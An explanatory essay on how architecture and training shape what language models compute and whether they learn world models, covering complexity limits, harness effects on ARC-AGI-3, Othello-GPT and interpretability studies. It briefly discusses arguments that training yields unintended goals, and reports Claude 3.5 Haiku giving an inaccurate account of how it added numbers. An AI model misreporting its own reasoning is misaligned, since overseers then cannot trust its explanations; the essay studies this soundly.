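In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues studied guess and check in matrix factorisation, a setting simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover a table of numbers from partial information. For example, if the first row is 1 and 2, and the second row is a multiple of the first and starts with 3, the missing number is 6. The network produces its table by multiplying several tables of weights together.

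They proved that guessing gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than chance. In a very wide network, each number in the final table is the sum of many random products, so the numbers become almost independent. A guess that matches the three known numbers is then no more likely to match the fourth.

Guessing works better in deeper networks, however. Multiplying many random tables together tends to stretch one direction much more than the others, which makes the rows of the result nearly multiples of each other. If each table stretched the same direction 1.5 times as much as the others, the product of ten tables would stretch it about 58 times as much. Experiments with 5 by 5 tables agreed with both results. Depth helps here because the bias it creates matches the pattern in the data, which may not be true in other networks.

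Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. If a much smaller network could also explain the data, a network with parameters drawn at random from all the settings that fit the data will generalise. This is because a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If a large network needs only a few of its units, the rest can be switched off by keeping their inputs negative, and the weights that carry their outputs can then take any value. A simple solution therefore leaves most of the weights free and takes up an enormous volume of parameter space.

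In their bound, the number of examples needed grows with w × d × W × D, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network and W and D those of the large one. For a small network of width 5 and depth 2 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, that product is 100,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The product leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the requirement scales.

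The two papers study different networks, but their results on width are consistent, since Madhow and Wang's bound also gets weaker as W increases. Madhow and Wang call this random choice the "dumbest possible" learning rule and say it is infeasible to run. Their proof shows that an architecture can in principle be enough for generalisation, but it doesn't show how much the architecture contributes in a network trained by gradient descent.

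### Tests with up to 600 images

Peleg and Hein's experiments used very few images. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues used far more and supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement, so they tested sizes in between. To do this, they needed a way to find out how typical fits behave without waiting for random guesses to succeed.

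They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed for a similar counting problem. Every weight in their networks is either +1 or −1. The program flips a few weights at a time and records the network's accuracy on the training and test images. Each visit to a pair of accuracies increases that pair's penalty, which makes the program less likely to return to it. Eventually the program visits all the pairs about equally often, and the penalties show how common each pair is. For example, if networks with 70% test accuracy are 100 times as common as networks with 80%, their penalty has to be 100 times as large to even out the visits.

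The three networks had 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights. They classified MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing into ten categories after training on 30, 300 or 600 images. Each pair in the table gives, in per cent, the test accuracy of the most common kind of network that fits all the training images, followed by the average accuracy from gradient descent.

| Images | Training set | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
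|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 | 29.5 / 55.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 68.7 / 84.1 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 | 72.9 / 85.5 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 | 32.4 / 53.6 | 33.4 / 61.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 62.0 / 77.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 | 65.6 / 71.0 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Gradient descent's advantage for the base network on MNIST fell from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. It also fell in the other cases, although it rose again between 300 and 600 images for the deeper network on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as data increases.

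The trend is less clear if the comparison uses errors. With 30 MNIST images, the typical random fit of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the network trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Part of the shrinking gap on MNIST may come from both methods getting closer to 100% accuracy, so it is risky to assume that the gap disappears with more data.

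The gradient descent figures in the table use the whole training set for every step. Training on small random batches gave a lower average in all nine MNIST comparisons, so gradient descent's advantage over random fits on MNIST doesn't depend on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Random fits did slightly better in the wider network than in the base network in five of six cases, unlike in Peleg and Hein's tests, so the effect of width seems to depend on the network and the task.

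All of these networks are tiny, yet the longest run took 645 hours. Llama 3.1 405B has about 2.7 million times as many parameters as the largest of these networks, and each of its parameters can take many more than two values. Nobody has measured what a typical random fit of a large language model would be like, so the evidence about such models is indirect.

### Arguments that count possible goals

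Some arguments that advanced AI is dangerous depend on an answer to this question. According to these arguments, a trained system will probably have a goal its developers did not intend, because many different goals would make it behave well in training and very few of those are the intended ones.

This conclusion follows only if training is about equally likely to produce each of the goals. Suppose 1,000 goals fit the training data and one of them is intended. If all are equally likely, the developers get the intended goal 0.1% of the time. But if a million times as many parameter settings produce the intended goal as produce any one of the others, a randomly chosen setting that fits the data will produce the intended goal 99.9% of the time. If one of the unintended goals has that advantage, the intended one almost never appears. Gradient descent could shift these odds further in either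 direction. The argument therefore needs a claim about inductive bias as well as a count of goals.

A bias towards simplicity does not necessarily favour what the developers want. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits next to a band of colour, where either the digit or the colour was enough to determine the right answer. The intended task was to read the digit, but networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the colour.

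## What a predictor can compute, by architecture

An architecture makes some solutions more likely than others, and it rules out any function that no setting of its parameters can compute. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because it includes every program. Real language models can't include every program, and their limits differ with architecture even when they are all trained to predict the next token.

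### One pass through a transformer

A transformer runs each token through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in the largest current models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each layer uses attention, which lets a token draw on results from earlier positions, and processes all the tokens in a prompt at once. A longer prompt therefore adds calculations to each layer, but not steps that build on one another.

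William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that anything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. They assume that the number of bits the transformer uses for each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The circuits can be wider for longer inputs, but the longest chain of gates stays the same length. The number of gates must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The gates can count, for instance by checking whether more than half of their inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the theorem to much higher numerical precision, which it describes as far beyond what is practical.

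Merrill and Sabharwal think the limit comes from parallelism. Transformers are quick to train because a chip can process all positions in a text at once, and TC⁰ is roughly the class of problems that enough processors can solve in constant time. They expect any architecture that developers can train at massive scale to have similar limits.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A prompt lists a long series of swaps and asks for the final order.

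| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

With two cups, a shallow circuit only has to check whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With more cups, the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. Three or four cups have regularities that a shallow circuit can exploit, but five cups do not have them. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems solved by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

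Most specialists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass.

The words "every number" are important because the number of layers needed grows slowly with the number of swaps. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. If each round took two layers, a 100-layer transformer could handle about 10¹⁵ swaps, far more than any prompt could hold. For this task, the theorem therefore matters less in practice than whether training finds the pairing method.

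The limit is more serious for problems that nobody knows how to shorten in this way, such as working out whether a conclusion follows from a large set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". This problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

### What written steps add

With chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after every swap. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next swap, so a single pass can easily compute it. The model runs another pass for each token it writes, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the chain of thought.

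The general proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains how a transformer can imitate one by keeping track of the machine's state and the tape's contents in the tokens it writes. To read a particular place on the tape, the transformer can look back for the last token that recorded a change there.

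*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how what a transformer can compute depends on the number of steps it writes. The table includes these results without logarithmic factors.

| Steps written, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, and nothing that takes it much more than n² |
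| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) states general bounds for a transformer that writes r intermediate steps after a question of n tokens. The transformer can do whatever a Turing machine does in about r steps, and a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in about r² + n² steps. The r² term arises because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. For a 1,000-token question and 10,000 tokens of working, the transformer can do the work of at least about 10,000 Turing machine steps and at most about 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

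P includes sorting a list, finding the shortest route on a map and solving a system of linear equations. A next-token predictor can therefore in principle solve such problems if it is allowed to write out its working. But Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes is probably too many in practice for a large model. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps would mean writing a million tokens, and n³ steps a billion.

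### Recurrent and looped networks

A recurrent network can track the cups without writing anything. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so the network can hold the current order in its running state and update it after each swap, for as long as the swaps continue.

A recurrent network can remember only what fits in its fixed-size state. A state of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 2,000 bytes, while 5,000 random letters need about 2,900, so a network with that state can't repeat the letters exactly. A transformer can look back at them. A traditional recurrent network also has to read its training text one token at a time, which makes training slow.

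State space models use simpler updates that a chip can compute in parallel. But in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that the common versions are also limited to TC⁰. These models therefore probably can't track five cups in sequences of every length either, as the argument about parallelism predicts.

Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes this as separating a network's depth from its number of parameters. A block of 25 layers that runs four times is as deep as a 100-layer transformer but has about a quarter of the parameters.

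Looping is one kind of latent reasoning, in which intermediate results stay as lists of numbers instead of becoming text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a transformer's internal state contains thousands of numbers, so a model loses a lot of information when it turns its state into a token. Latent reasoning avoids this loss between steps, but developers can't read the intermediate results.

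A fixed number of loops still gives a fixed depth, so the TC⁰ limit remains. Looped transformers gain an advantage when the number of loops can grow with the input. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can perform any deterministic computation that chain of thought can perform in the same number of steps. It also cites a result that they can do strictly more than chain of thought when the number of steps is limited to the logarithm of the input length. In the cups example, the advantage comes from merging all the neighbouring pairs of swaps at once in each loop. This takes 10 loops for 1,024 swaps, while a model that writes the order after every swap needs 1,024 updates.

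GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, apparently uses a design of this kind, which TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* calls "recurrent depth". According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to reports about the design by saying that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is correct, a single pass through Astra is still fairly shallow, and the model needs written steps for long calculations.

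### What a network can learn from its prompt

These theorems are about what some setting of the parameters can compute. An upper limit such as TC⁰ holds however the network was trained, but a proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that gradient descent will find them. The proofs also use idealised transformers, for example with numerical precision that increases as the text gets longer.

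In-context learning is when a network learns from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. It is a useful case because researchers have both a construction and tests of trained networks. The network may learn by fitting a small temporary model to the examples as it processes them.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed how a layer of attention could do this. In the two examples from the first section, the right answer is 3 when x is 1 and 5 when x is 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and predicts w·x. If w starts at 0, the slope is −13, and a gradient step of size 0.1 raises w to 1.3. For a new input of 3, the model then predicts 3.9.

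A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without computing w. It multiplies each example's x by the new x, by the example's right answer and by 0.1, then adds up the results. The first example contributes 0.1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 and the second contributes 0.1 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 3.0, for a total of 3.9. More layers can carry out more steps.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small networks made of such layers on many problems of this type. A single trained layer behaved almost exactly like one gradient step, so training did produce the construction in this simple setting. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, apparently because they also corrected for the curvature of the loss.

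Later tests found differences between in-context learning and gradient descent. *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers trained on similar problems improved from layer to layer more like Newton's method, which uses second derivatives and needs far fewer steps. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) tested a real language model, LLaMA, comparing the effect of putting examples in its prompt with the effect of training it on them. The order of the examples, among other details, affected the two differently. A network can learn to carry out something like gradient descent internally, but there is little evidence that large language models usually learn from their prompts this way.

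### Apple's puzzle experiments

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested trained models on their ability to carry out long procedures. They used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps, and a simulator checked every move. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

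"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with similar models that answer more directly. On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

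Two other findings were more surprising. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models collapsed, the models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, barely changed the difficulty at which it collapsed.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The paper contained some errors, and he later described it as partly a joke. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet the Apple researchers had marked models as failing them. He also argued that the models could not fit the longer Tower of Hanoi solutions within their output limit. At 10 tokens per move, the solution for 15 discs would take about 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When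 he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models wrote correct programs.

Both objections hold for the largest puzzles, but neither explains the failures on smaller ones. The solution for ten discs takes only about 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on river crossings with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

A better explanation for part of the collapse is that a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long solution. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 1,023 moves without a mistake in about 36% of attempts, and one that is right 99% of the time almost never does. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore good evidence that the models couldn't carry out the method reliably, but weak evidence that they didn't know it. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which only show that a transformer with suitable parameters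 could carry out the method. The experiment used models from early 2025 or before, so it is also weak evidence about current ones.

### The system around the model

When a model writes a program that prints the moves, something outside the model must run it to solve the puzzle. In that sense, the tools and memory around a model are also part of the architecture. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's ARC test, has measured unusually clearly how much they matter.

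ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 unfamiliar games. A player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1%.

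People solved every game, but at the launch in March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.37%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the low score of OpenAI's model partly to the harness, the program that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

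OpenAI changed both settings, so its harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With the same parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Chain of thought lets a model carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, so deleting it after each move removes much of that benefit. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings of this kind as fair because they are available to every customer and OpenAI didn't develop them for the test. He still rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. An earlier experiment with Duke University supports this distinction. Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

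When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its private reasoning and summarised long conversations. The table shows results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for five of the six settings that control how much the model reasons.

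| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same comparison. On the game and setting combinations that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Keeping its earlier reasoning apparently saved the model from repeating it.

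The model itself had also improved a great deal, since Astra's 62.7% is about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score under the Standard harness. The Next Web warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because that mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the harness.

It is less certain how far such gains extend beyond this kind of game. Developers of recent models could study the published format, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.8 much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

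## Whether predictors learn the process behind their data

Even if an architecture can compute the right function, training may produce a cruder one. A predictor trained on lists of game moves or driving directions might learn a world model, which is an internal representation of the process that produced the data, such as the game's board and rules or the network of streets. Or it might learn only surface regularities, such as which moves tend to follow which.

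Accurate predictions alone can't show whether a predictor has learned the process behind its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that gives every column the same probability and keeps no record of the board predicts a legal move in over 99% of positions. Researchers therefore look inside a network, alter what they find there, or test the network on a different task.

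### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. Each square was an arbitrary token, so the data didn't include the board, the rules or which squares were neighbours.

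On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Here, the fact was whether a square was empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. This comparison matters because even random weights preserve some information about the moves, and a powerful probe can work out part of the answer itself.

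A good probe result shows that the information is in the network, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the network's internal numbers until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and then letting the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the information about the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

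The network's predictions changed to match the altered board almost perfectly. Over 1,000 cases, the predicted set of moves contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have reached the altered board, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have memorised the right moves for impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from an internal board.

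The successful probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, while the first probes were trained to detect black and white. Suppose an internal number is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". For a black disc it is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so a linear probe for "black" gets no consistent signal. With the new labels, simple vector arithmetic was enough to edit the network's internal representation of the board.

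In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout.

### Planning a rhyme

The process behind ordinary text includes the people who wrote it. Someone writing a rhyming couplet often chooses the last word before writing the rest of the line, so a good predictor of poetry might do something similar. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

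The researchers gave the model a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". To trace how it did this, they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to lead up to it.

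They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, injecting the "green" feature worked only at the line break. This suggests that the features have a specific role in planning, since otherwise they should have made the word more likely wherever the researchers injected them.

Training a transformer to predict one token at a time can produce planning because its prediction of the last word uses its calculations at earlier positions. Training to reduce the loss on the last word therefore also adjusts those calculations.

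Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The experiments show that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe this work as qualitative and propose much simpler tests of planning, which they apply to rhymes and question answering.

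### Invented languages

Some people take the phrase "stochastic parrots" to mean that a language model's behaviour depends only on which words and symbols tend to occur together. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this strong version of the claim in their September preprint, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They invented languages whose rules conflict with the patterns of ordinary text, then described them to several models in plain English, without examples.

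One test used letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition, the prompt listed these pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In another, the prompt contained the same list but asked for an ordinary English story. A model that merely echoes its prompt should use the rare pairs about equally often in both conditions. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in 50 outputs per condition. The researchers cleaned the outputs of the first three models but not those of Llama.

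| Model | English story, no list | English story, list in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama, base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first three models clearly responded to the prompt's instructions for using the list. In a harder task, some models produced the exact correct translation even though it shared no characters with the prompt. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight training collections for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

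This is good evidence against the strong claim for those models, but weaker evidence about prediction alone. The researchers included Llama because it was a base model, and the difference between its two list conditions in this test could easily be due to chance, though it showed some sign of following the rules in easier tasks. The results also don't rebut Bender and Koller's argument, since a system could follow rules about symbols without connecting them to anything outside language.

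### Directions without a map

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment in 2024 used taxi trips in Manhattan. They represented each trip as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. A network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the network's internal activations 91% of the time.

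The researchers then compared different routes to the same intersection. If two drivers are at the same place with the same destination, the same directions are open to both, however they got there. A network with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations after either route. The network scored 0.10 out of 1. Another network, trained on random walks through the city, scored 0.50.

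They also drew the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. To check whether a few errors could explain this, they drew a second map from correct directions with random errors added at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one.

The flaws mattered when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each step, their program had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. The table shows the share of trips that remained valid.

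| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route training lists averaged about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of trips would include at least one. About a third of trips failed, so a single detour apparently made most of the trips that included one fail.

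The random-walk network probably coped better because random walks pass through each intersection in many different ways, while the shortest routes never include a wrong turn and a recovery. It was also larger than the shortest-route network and trained on about 39 times as many tokens, but these differences probably don't explain the result. A third network was as large as the random-walk network and trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route network, but its training routes were only slight variations on the shortest ones. With a 1% chance of a detour, only 52% of its trips remained valid.

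The same pattern appeared in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on championship games. With detours, the network trained on random games still played almost perfectly legal games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity, in which the force between two masses is proportional to their product divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it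 predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

They then used a transfer test, which gives a trained network some data on a new task and examines how the network extends those data to new cases. The new task was to predict the force on a planet. An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger force but is also harder to move. The researchers therefore supplied the force at two moments in each test system. The force at other moments can be calculated from the planet's distance using Newton's law. For example, if the force is 4 at a distance of 1, it is 1 at a distance of 2.

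The network's predictions were poor. A program searched for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and none resembled Newton's. Three didn't depend on distance at all. The same search found the correct law in all five samples when it was run on the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. That method had an advantage, since the network had to infer the masses, but the result shows that the formula search worked.

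The network may not have needed a force law to predict a planet's next position. The simulated planets don't affect one another, so each one stays on its ellipse, and continuing the curve is enough.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. The numbers that represent a token start out random, so at first the network represents neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, the best linear reading of a coordinate captured only about 86% of its variation, which makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

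Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so the transformer would cope with its own small errors. They report that it then learned to fit ellipses. When they also let it use only the most recent positions, it developed a representation of Newton's forces.

A planet's motion along one axis shows why the restriction helps. If its last two positions were 10 and 9, it would next reach 8 with no force acting on it. If it reaches 7.8 instead, gravity caused the difference of 0.2. A network that sees only the last two positions has to estimate the force, but one that sees a long stretch of the orbit can extend the curve without doing so.

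This is evidence that, with a suitable design, prediction can lead to something like Newton's law. However, Liu and colleagues already knew the law when they chose the design, and their simplified orbits are all around a sun of the same mass.

### Learning enough to predict

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible if a predictor learns only the parts of the process that lower its loss on its training data. Random Othello games lead to a huge variety of positions, and the legal moves depend on the board, so representing the board lowers the loss. Championship games and shortest routes cover far fewer situations, and a set of narrower rules can predict them nearly as well as a representation of the full process could.

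Even a network trained on random games may represent only part of the board accurately. A probe that classifies 98.3% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about a third of the time if its errors were independent. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to output the whole board. When the network got the board wrong, the board it produced often still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. In a transfer test that assigned arbitrary labels to different boards, the networks also tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

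But pretraining on moves did help with some new tasks. A pretrained transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The interventions by Li and colleagues show that a network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves, but in the transfer tests this knowledge carried over only partly to other tasks.

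The architecture also matters. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the steps of an agent moving along a line with up to five positions. In transfer tests, the transformer was less consistent about the agent's position than the recurrent networks and state space models. A likely reason is that the other models have to update a stored state at each step, while a transformer can compute each prediction directly from the whole list of steps.

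A patchwork of methods can still give correct answers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the 1.

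### Larger models

Most of these networks are small and trained on one kind of data. Large language models are trained on far more varied data, but the few similar tests of them have also found inconsistencies. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its judgments about which further statements were allowed often differed between the two sets, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test.

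The 2025 paper includes a test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt didn't say that the values to predict were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence, especially about the models of late 2026.

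*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tested whether each of seven frontier models gives probabilities that are consistent with one another. For example, a model might assign a 40% chance to a bridge being closed, a 90% chance to a delay if it is closed, and a 20% chance to a delay if it is open. The overall chance of a delay must then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. If the model gives 60% when asked directly, it is off by 12 points. The study also reworded the questions to separate lasting contradictions from answers that merely vary with the wording.

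Two of the models were consistent to within about 2 points on average, while three had persistent contradictions that differed from question to question. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more consistent. A persistent contradiction means a model's answers can't all come from one coherent picture of the situation. Consistency is weaker evidence, since answers could agree with one another and still be wrong. Within every model, though, the answers with the largest contradictions tended to be inaccurate.

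## What prediction from data cannot settle about causes and facts

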